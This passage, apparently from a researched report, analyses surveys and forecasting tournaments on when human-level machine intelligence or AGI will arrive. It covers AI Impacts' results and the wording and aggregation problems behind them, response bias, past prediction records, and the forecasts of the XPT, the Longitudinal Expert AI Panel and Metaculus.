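| 2006, AI@50 | 123 conference attendees | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 (middle answer) | Over 50 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 from four groups (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 |
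| 2013, their most-cited authors | 29 (29%) | The same | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016, AI Impacts | 352 conference authors (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of three conferences | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 | 50 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | Conference authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 conference authors (17%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
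| 2023, AI Impacts | 2,778 conference authors (15%) | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024, AI Impacts | 1,580 conference authors (10%) | The same | 2042 | 18 |

### What moved after 2022

Only the four AI Impacts rounds in this table can be compared over time, because they share a definition and a method. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year, as one would expect if researchers had a fairly stable date in mind and had seen nothing to change it. These answers do not fit the rule that AGI is always about 25 years away. Over the next two and a half years, the forecast date moved 18 years earlier.

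Most of that change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. In this period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, other companies released rival chatbots, and prominent researchers signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. No survey can establish which of these events changed people's minds, but changes in the questions or the sample seem unlikely to explain the shift. AI Impacts points out that the questions were mostly identical. The 2023 round drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers.

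Forecasts for particular abilities changed much less. Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners would take for a new one by a famous singer. Among the 32 tasks included in both rounds, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The average shift was one year, compared with thirteen for HLMI.

Part of the difference arises because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, and a date that close cannot move much earlier. The same limit applies to the 10 percent date for HLMI, which moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. Even so, most respondents do not seem to have changed their view of the near future much. They became more willing to believe that the remaining, harder abilities would follow within a couple of decades. Researchers have the least evidence about those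 abilities, so the 13-year change may reflect a general impression of fast progress more than a detailed reassessment.

Researchers had felt for some time that progress was speeding up. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first round, 65 percent said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 11 percent said it had slowed. Yet the forecast date for HLMI was 2061, so believing that progress was accelerating evidently did not lead researchers to expect HLMI soon.

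### Answers about an intelligence explosion

The AI Impacts question about an intelligence explosion sets a deadline of five years for a tenfold speed-up in technological progress. The median answer stayed in the "about even" band through the first three rounds, but only just. In 2016, the answers were:

| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
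| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The most sceptical answer was the most common, chosen by more than twice as many people as the most confident one. According to AI Impacts, 51 percent of respondents rated the argument "about even" or better in 2016, and 54 percent did in 2022.

In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty. The thirty-year figure was again 80 percent in 2022, when AI Impacts gave a tenfold increase as an example of a dramatic one. The median respondent that year also gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI.

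These answers are compatible, because someone can expect progress to become ten times faster eventually, as capable machines gradually spread into laboratories and factories, and still doubt that a feedback loop would cause this within five years. In Vinge's terms, the median researcher thinks a soft takeoff is likely and is undecided about anything much faster. A soft takeoff after HLMI in 2060 would have put the transformation of the world near the end of the century, long after Vinge's window had closed.

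In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, or by about 2042, only five years before their date for HLMI. If AI takes over AI research that late, self-improvement has little time to bring the HLMI date forward.

AI Impacts also asked respondents to imagine that there had been only half as much of each input to AI progress over the past decade. On average, they thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. An intelligence explosion driven by software would need the opposite, because it would mainly multiply research effort while the supply of chips stayed roughly the same. The result is only weak evidence against one, since halving the number of researchers is very different from multiplying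 it a thousandfold. Also, so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some of them had misunderstood the question.

### How old the newest answers are

The 2042 figure that AI Impacts published in September 2026 is based on answers from December 2024, and AI Impacts chose the respondents because they had published in 2023. People often quote the figure as what AI researchers currently think because of its publication date. Employees of the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably underrepresented because, as Portfolio reports, those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

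A survey held today would probably produce an earlier date. Between the last two rounds, the date moved five years earlier in about fourteen months. At that rate it would now be roughly 2034, but this extrapolates from only two points, and the date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. People who work on preventing AI catastrophes show some sign of a further shift. They used to place their worst fears about a decade away and now speak of the next few years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But this group was already worried, and conference authors as a whole may not have followed them.

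The news site Cybernews ran the only newer poll of researchers that includes dates, online from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll is far too small to replace the AI Impacts series. Playtech reports that 22.3 percent of respondents think AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expect it within two years, and 19.4 percent expect it in three to five years. These groups make up about two thirds of respondents, which would put the median date around 2030.

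With 103 respondents, each of these percentages would have a margin of error of about eight points even if Cybernews had sampled at random from all researchers. Respondents could qualify by having contributed to a preprint, which may not have been peer-reviewed. The definition is also much easier to meet than that of HLMI, since it requires only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person and no physical work.

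The poll's question about self-improvement has a similar problem. About 26 percent said recursive self-improvement already exists, but Cybernews described it as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. Someone could answer yes because AI now writes much of the code for its successors, without expecting the tenfold acceleration that AI Impacts asks about. And 52 percent of respondents thought AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with a date around 2030 unless many of them expect the breakthrough very soon.

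## How far the researchers' dates can be trusted

People usually quote AI Impacts' 2023 survey for one date, a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The same survey produced a date of 2116 from respondents who answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. Adamczewski reanalysed the data in 2024, pooled the two questions and got 2073. These dates differ because of how AI Impacts worded its questions and how analysts combined thousands of answers into one curve, not because of new information about AI.

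### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents to date HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, and a different random group to date the full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

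Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or only slightly later if combining tasks into a job is difficult. Respondents in every round have put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio.

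| Round | Even-odds year for HLMI | Even-odds year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Taken together, the 2023 dates imply that machines will do everything better and more cheaply than people from 2047, yet there will be some occupation they can't do until 2116. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers expect people to wait several generations to make full use of such machines while AI does the AI research. Possibly none of them do, since nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

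In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract.

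The occupations that the FAOL group named give only limited support to the suspicion that people thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The largest category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). Apart from healthcare, these are mostly desk and laboratory jobs, many of them similar to the respondents' own.

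Misreading seems a more likely cause. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents took FAOL to require businesses to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their review, describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment. If specialists on AGI forecasts can misread the definition, researchers filling in a questionnaire quickly could too. The later date would then partly reflect how fast respondents expect economies to change.

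Most readers never see the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the dates; six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it helps explain why 2047 is treated as the survey's result and 2116 gets little attention.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

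AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would be until HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

The raw medians from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates, do not lie on the same curve:

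| Time from the survey | Chance of HLMI, from people asked for a year | Chance of HLMI, from people asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2028) | 10% | |
| 10 years (2033) | | 10% |
| 20 years (2043) | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years (2063) | | 50% |
| 50 years (2073) | 90% | |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the question, with the same definition of HLMI in both. Those asked for a year gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2043, 20 years out, while those asked for a probability reached 50 percent only at 2063, 40 years out. The form of the question alone seems to have moved the date by two decades.

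The same thing happens with much narrower predictions. When AI Impacts asked about retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85 percent of people thought the chance would reach 50 percent by 2043 or earlier, so the first group's median view would have been unusually sceptical in the second.

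Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, which put HLMI 17 years away for people asked for a year and 34 years away for people asked for a probability. These figures differ from the raw medians because they come from averaging whole curves. The published figure of 24 years, or 2047, gives the two groups equal weight because Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gets more accurate answers.

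The shift towards earlier dates holds despite this problem. In 2023 even the fixed-years form, which gave later dates than the other form, gave 34 years, compared with a combined figure of 37 in 2022. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so a roughly constant bias would mostly cancel in comparisons between rounds. It would still affect 2047 as a calendar date.

A third calculation avoids asking for a date at all. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it. If a fraction *f* of the distance took *T* years, the rest will take

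*T* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

years at the same speed. Someone who has spent five years in an area and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance would get 20 more years. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and very far from the 93 years for FAOL. This supports the earlier date a little, but each respondent was judging a single area of AI, and the slowest area determines when machines can do everything.

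### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts has to fit a curve to each respondent's three points before it can combine answers about different years. Adamczewski reconsidered how to fit and merge the curves, and then also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers.

Before analyzing the answers in 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of them from 206 people who said an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible. They kept answers of "never" and recorded them as 100 million years.

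**Fitting the curve.** The gamma distribution that AI Impacts uses has two adjustable numbers. These are enough to match any two of a respondent's points exactly, but usually not all three. The computer therefore picks the curve with the smallest total error, where *p*ᵢ is the respondent's probability at point *i* and *q*ᵢ is the curve's:

squared error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Adamczewski objects that this treats a gap of a few percentage points as equally serious everywhere. In one case the respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. That turns a one-in-ten chance of being wrong into one in several thousand. He prefers the log loss:

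log loss = −Σ [*p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) log(1 − *q*ᵢ)]

Suppose one curve passes through 50 percent where the respondent said 60, and another passes through 99.98 percent where the respondent said 90. The squared error is about 0.01 in both cases, but the penalty added by log loss is about 26 times larger for the second curve.

More than 15 percent of the original fits were extremely poor by this standard. Adamczewski replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The full method, which he developed himself, is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the result. Replacing the bad fits made almost no difference to the merged curve, so this criticism, though correct, gives no reason to distrust the 2047 date.

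AI Impacts merges the respondents' curves by taking the mean of their probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2060 at 0, 0, 5, 60 and 100 percent. The mean is 33 percent and the median is 5. For 2150 they say 0, 80, 95, 100 and 100 percent, so the mean is 75 percent and the median is 95. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher, which makes the group appear more certain about when FAOL will happen.

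The real answers about FAOL look much like this example. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near 100%. The median jumps from one cluster to the other as the share of respondents in each changes.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work, because the people who said "never" push the mean answer for the year with even odds of FAOL to about 784,000 years away. Another way to combine the forecasts is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If two people say 1 percent and 10 percent, it gives 3.2 percent. If the first person says 0.1 percent instead, it gives 1.0 percent, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5 to 5.05 percent. But anyone who answers exactly 0 or 100 percent forces the result to 0 or 100, and many respondents did.

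Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one merges probabilities or years.

He then treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings for one event and pooled the answers with equal weight. Fewer people had answered about FAOL, so he resampled their answers to match the number for HLMI.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
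|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date here is 2110 instead of the published 2116 because Adamczewski reran the analysis with new code.

Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers explains most of the move from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski notes that his method and AI Impacts' give very similar 50 percent dates when each is applied to one question at a time. Switching to the median has more effect on later dates. His 80 percent date, 2103, is earlier than the original one for HLMI alone, even though he included the FAOL group's much later forecasts.

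He has only moderate confidence in pooling. Whether it makes sense depends on why the gap exists. If both groups were answering the same question and the wording pushed their answers in opposite directions, a date in between is a sensible compromise. If many of the FAOL group were predicting adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and isn't a valid date for either. The misreading by Sarma and colleagues makes the second possibility hard to dismiss, so 2073 is more useful as evidence of how much the wording matters than as a replacement for 2047.

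Adamczewski is most confident about showing how much the respondents disagree, a change that doesn't affect the dates. On his pooled curve, a quarter of them gave less than a 1 percent chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. With thousands of respondents, the band would be narrow even if they disagreed widely. He recommends reporting two points, a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, and avoiding a single year wherever possible.

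### Who answers

Response rates to the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace writes that the 2023 rate of 15 percent is typical or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, but about 10 percent for those sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way had a response rate of 4 percent.

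A low response rate skews the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50, sending several reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also used public information to compare 369 people who replied in 2023 with 589 who didn't. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among those who replied as among those who didn't, and the share of women was 66 percent as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply.

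Most of these traits had no clear connection with the dates people gave. The exception was a first degree from Asia. Researchers with one had an HLMI date 11 years earlier and were 84 percent as likely as average to reply. They made up about 39 percent of the people who answered the HLMI question, but should have made up about 46 percent. Correcting for that would make the overall date earlier by roughly a year, which is much less than the effects of wording.

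Critics have worried more that people alarmed about AI are keener to take part. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive, so people with a strong interest in the subject cannot account for much of the result. Less reassuringly, this also means that the date comes mostly from people who know how AI systems work but had not studied when HLMI might arrive.

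Grace's published replies deal mainly with the survey's estimates of extinction risk. She shows, for example, that people who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else, but she offers no equivalent test for the dates. She accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent across framings and advises treating them as rough estimates. She argues that it is still worth asking because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and an open guess from thousands of informed people is often better than an unstated one from whoever is in charge.

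AI Impacts never invited staff at the leading AI companies who no longer publish, so the comparison of people who replied with people who didn't could not cover them. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and employees of one of these companies, Anthropic. Among the Anthropic staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

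If the AI Impacts sample had included more company staff, its date would therefore probably have been earlier. How much earlier is unclear, because Sacher and colleagues compared the staff with the public, not with other researchers. It is also uncertain whether the earlier date would have been more accurate. Anthropic's employees may forecast better because they see new systems early, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial stake in that progress.

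### The record of past predictions

Averaging poor forecasts can produce a better one if their errors point in different directions. Grace and colleagues mention this as a reason to take the combined date seriously even though individual answers vary so much. But averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, such as the effect of the question's form. The remaining check is how earlier predictions turned out.

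In the best-known study of such dates, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from 1950 onwards by researchers, writers and others. The dates varied widely, but more than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Any such prediction made before 1987 had already failed by the time they wrote. Predictors may favour dates about twenty years away because these are near enough to interest people but far enough off that the predictors won't have to answer for them soon.

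Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, a finding people still cite. In 2016 Grace traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore doesn't show that expertise is no help in predicting when AI will arrive. Its sample is also skewed, because someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to publish a date.

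The survey dates used to fall well outside the cluster, at 45 years ahead in 2016 and 38 in 2022. The two newest are 24 and 18 years ahead, inside the cluster or on its edge. This removes one reason to think the surveys were free of the old habit of predicting about 20 years ahead. The new dates could still be right, since 20 years before any event, the correct forecast is 20 years.

Some also suspect that people predict AI will arrive just in time to benefit them. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it were true, predicted dates would cluster just before the end of each predictor's expected lifespan. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern and did not find it.

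The 2023 survey allows another rough test of the Maes-Garreau law, under which older researchers should give much nearer dates than younger ones because they have less time left. Grace and colleagues found that years spent in the field made no significant difference to the date people gave for HLMI. They had this information for only about 200 people, and time in the field is an imperfect stand-in for age, but an effect as large as the law implies should have been visible. Also, almost no one who expected FAOL in 2116 could have hoped to live to see it.

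### Milestones that have come due

No one can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but the surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and some of those dates have passed. If the forecasts are good, AI should be able to do about half of the tasks by their predicted dates, and the misses should not all be of the same type.

Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later between 2016 and 2023. This is misleading as evidence that AI progressed more slowly than researchers expected, because AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that AI could arguably already do, and its method cannot produce a date in the past. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to do a task by 2020 and it did, the 2023 survey would still show a later date.

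Comparing the 2016 forecasts with events gives a more mixed picture, although somebody has to judge whether each task has really been done, and the descriptions leave room for argument:

| Task | Even-odds year, from the 2016 round | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Late: people still beat the programs in that year's contest |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | About 2022 | Late: no robot could do it at that speed by then |
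| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | About three years early, with GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | About 25 years early |

The Putnam forecast was the furthest off. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The company ran the test itself, and the model had far more computing time than a student gets, but even with a generous allowance for that, the forecast was decades too late.

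Researchers had partly corrected this by 2023, when they expected a Putnam win within ten years. They still placed harder mathematics among the last tasks AI would master, expecting it to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems fit for a top journal in 22, and solve a famous open problem in 27. Nine months later, as Grace and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Research is much harder than a contest for school pupils, but the speed of the change suggests that the researchers had the order wrong and that AI will do research mathematics before it can wire a house.

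Five tasks are too few to support an exact correction, but written and mathematical work has tended to arrive earlier than researchers predicted, and robotics later. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on whichever ability comes last, and slow progress in robotics could keep 2047 from being much too late. That date could still be much too late for definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive work, because they exclude robotics and depend on the abilities that researchers have most clearly expected too late.

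## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction platforms

Few researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had thought much about when AI would match people, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. The organisers of forecasting projects try to correct both weaknesses. They recruit people with a record of accurate predictions, usually alongside experts, and state in advance what will settle each question. Participants can often revise their answers, and the organisers score the answers once the outcome is clear. The projects still haven't produced agreement, and since 2022 their even-odds dates for some version of AGI have ranged from 2028 to the late 2070s.

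A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score. If someone gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

(*p* − *o*)²

Someone who gave 80 percent to an event that happened gets a penalty of 0.04, and someone who gave it 20 percent gets 0.64. Under this rule, a person who believes the chance is 70 percent does best, on average, by saying 70 percent.

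Superforecasters earned that title in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, mostly by forecasting well on political and economic questions with near deadlines. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI systems have since matched superforecasters on questions of this kind. No person or AI system has a comparable record for forecasts thirty years ahead.

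### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its organisers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether skill at short-range forecasting correlates with particular views about the long run. Participants worked in teams for four months, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

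For questions about distant years, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to take a question about 2100 seriously, but little reward for an unusual view that turns out to be right.

Two questions concerned the arrival of AGI, and Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, sets out the answers. One asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2012–13 survey, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The other asked when a single "advanced AI" system, publicly known and tested, would meet four criteria:

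1. It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out.
2. It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
3. It does well on programming problems of the kind set in job interviews.
4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
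| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Even-odds year for the four-criteria system | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine the other one, so the last column says little about AI experts in general.

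The superforecasters' 2060 date is for the four-criteria system, though people usually quote it as their date for AGI. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers to the Bostrom question reaches a 50 percent chance in about 2077. Combining the two questions would suggest that the chance of AGI jumps from 20 to 50 percent during the 2050s, which the superforecasters never claimed.

A survey just after the tournament produced even later dates. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070, while the straight line through the Bostrom answers gives about 42 percent for that year. The stricter definition may explain some of the difference, but answers within the survey were also inconsistent. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least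 even odds by 2070, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Careful recruitment evidently doesn't remove the wording effects that make the researchers' surveys hard to interpret.

The teams mostly made familiar arguments. Forecasters who expected AGI sooner pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data. Others replied that this gave too much weight to a few good years, that training data might run out, and that the last part of the problem might be by far the hardest. Another argument for later dates was that we might live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI. Forecasters cited war as a reason for both earlier and later dates, since it could start an AI arms race or delay research.

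Discussion during the tournament narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' dates for the four-criteria system by 38 percent, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35 percent. Neither change shows who was right. People in a group can converge because they heard good arguments or because they don't want to stand out.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the same institute has run a standing panel of more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. The panel's purpose, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is to track these groups' beliefs through monthly surveys. Asking the same people each time avoids a problem with the surveys of researchers, in which the forecast date can change because different people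 replied.

The experts' conditional date of 2050 comes from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The word "every" makes this standard demanding. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants, but only the average air traffic controller, would fail. So would a more capable system that its developer kept for internal use. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's account gives a different standard, under which the system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person at a task is usually harder than beating the 90th percentile, so the mismatch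 makes the published dates harder to interpret.

The median superforecaster gave the same 80 percent chance before 2100 as the median expert, but a slightly earlier conditional year, 2047.

To find the overall chance of AGI by year *t*, multiply the conditional chance by the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at all:

P(by *t*) = 0.8 × P(by *t*, given that it arrives before 2100)

| By | Conditional chance (experts) | Overall chance |
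|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 puts the even-odds year at about 2057. The true curve probably flattens as it rises, since the 25 percentage points before the median take eleven years and the 25 after it take fifteen. This would make the even-odds year slightly earlier, but still in the later 2050s. The institute's highlights don't include quartiles for the superforecasters. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', their overall date is about 2054.

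The multiplication isn't strictly valid, because the 80 percent and the 2050 are medians from separate questions. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95, 80 and 30 percent, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, at 20, 50 and 80 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 19, 40 and 24 percent, with a median of 24 percent.

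The problem disappears if the people most confident in AGI also expect it soonest. Reversing the second set of answers gives overall chances of 76, 40 and 6 percent, and the median is 40 again. That pattern seems more natural, since the same beliefs about AI should affect both answers in the same direction. The later 2050s are therefore a reasonable reading of the experts' view, though only individual answers could confirm it.

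### Predicting what other panelists will say

The panelists predicted the date of a majority vote, which gives the question a clear way to resolve that "when will AGI exist?" lacks. But the vote could come years after the system if panelists disagree about whether it outperforms people in every occupation. The institute plans to run the panel through 2028, so a majority vote in 2050 would have to come from a successor panel.

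The first wave included a similar question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert answered 23 percent for "rapid", which the institute at first misreported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure of victory. Similarly, someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 30 whether they were 51 or 99 percent sure. The institute accepted the point and by early December 2025 had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

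Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, including AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. A member of the institute's team correctly replied that "best match" covers progress slower than the slow scenario, but calling that scenario slow may still have changed what people consider slow progress.

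The AGI question avoids the first mistake because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree. The forecast still depends on how future panelists will judge the evidence, and experts already disagree about current systems.

### Newer waves and explosive growth

The institute has published two later waves, from May to July 2026, and neither set of highlights includes a new date for AGI. In the ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Because the panel's definition of AGI includes the word "commercially", such a restriction could mean that AGI exists for some time before it meets the definition.

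In the tenth wave, experts forecast economic growth if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 in this scenario. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. Growth of 5 percent a year would double an economy in about fourteen years, which would be remarkable for a rich country but far from a singularity.

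The superforecasters of 2022 separated AGI from explosive growth even more sharply. They gave a 75 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2100, but less than a 3 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before then. The experts as a whole gave such growth a 19 percent chance, according to Hadshar. Growth is an imperfect test of Vinge's prediction, since superhuman minds could change or end human life without first affecting growth statistics. But an intelligence explosion that quickly transformed industry would raise measured growth, and most of these forecasters don't expect one even after AGI.

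### Metaculus and Samotsvety

The combined forecast on Metaculus gives more weight to recent answers, so it can react within days. The site has two main AGI questions. The easier one, for "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one, for the "first general AI system", also requires the system to assemble a model car from its instructions. Hadshar places the tournament's four criteria between the two in difficulty.

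Metaculus's date for the harder question was roughly 2070 in 2020 and 2040 by the end of October 2022. Longterm Wiki reports that it later moved to 2031, with a 25 percent chance by 2027. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Most of the change therefore came before ChatGPT, while the AI Impacts date hardly moved until after it. Either the Metaculus forecasters noticed the trend early, or they were more inclined to expect AGI soon and later events happened to favour them. Some participants in the 2022 tournament discounted Metaculus because they thought it was too optimistic about AI.

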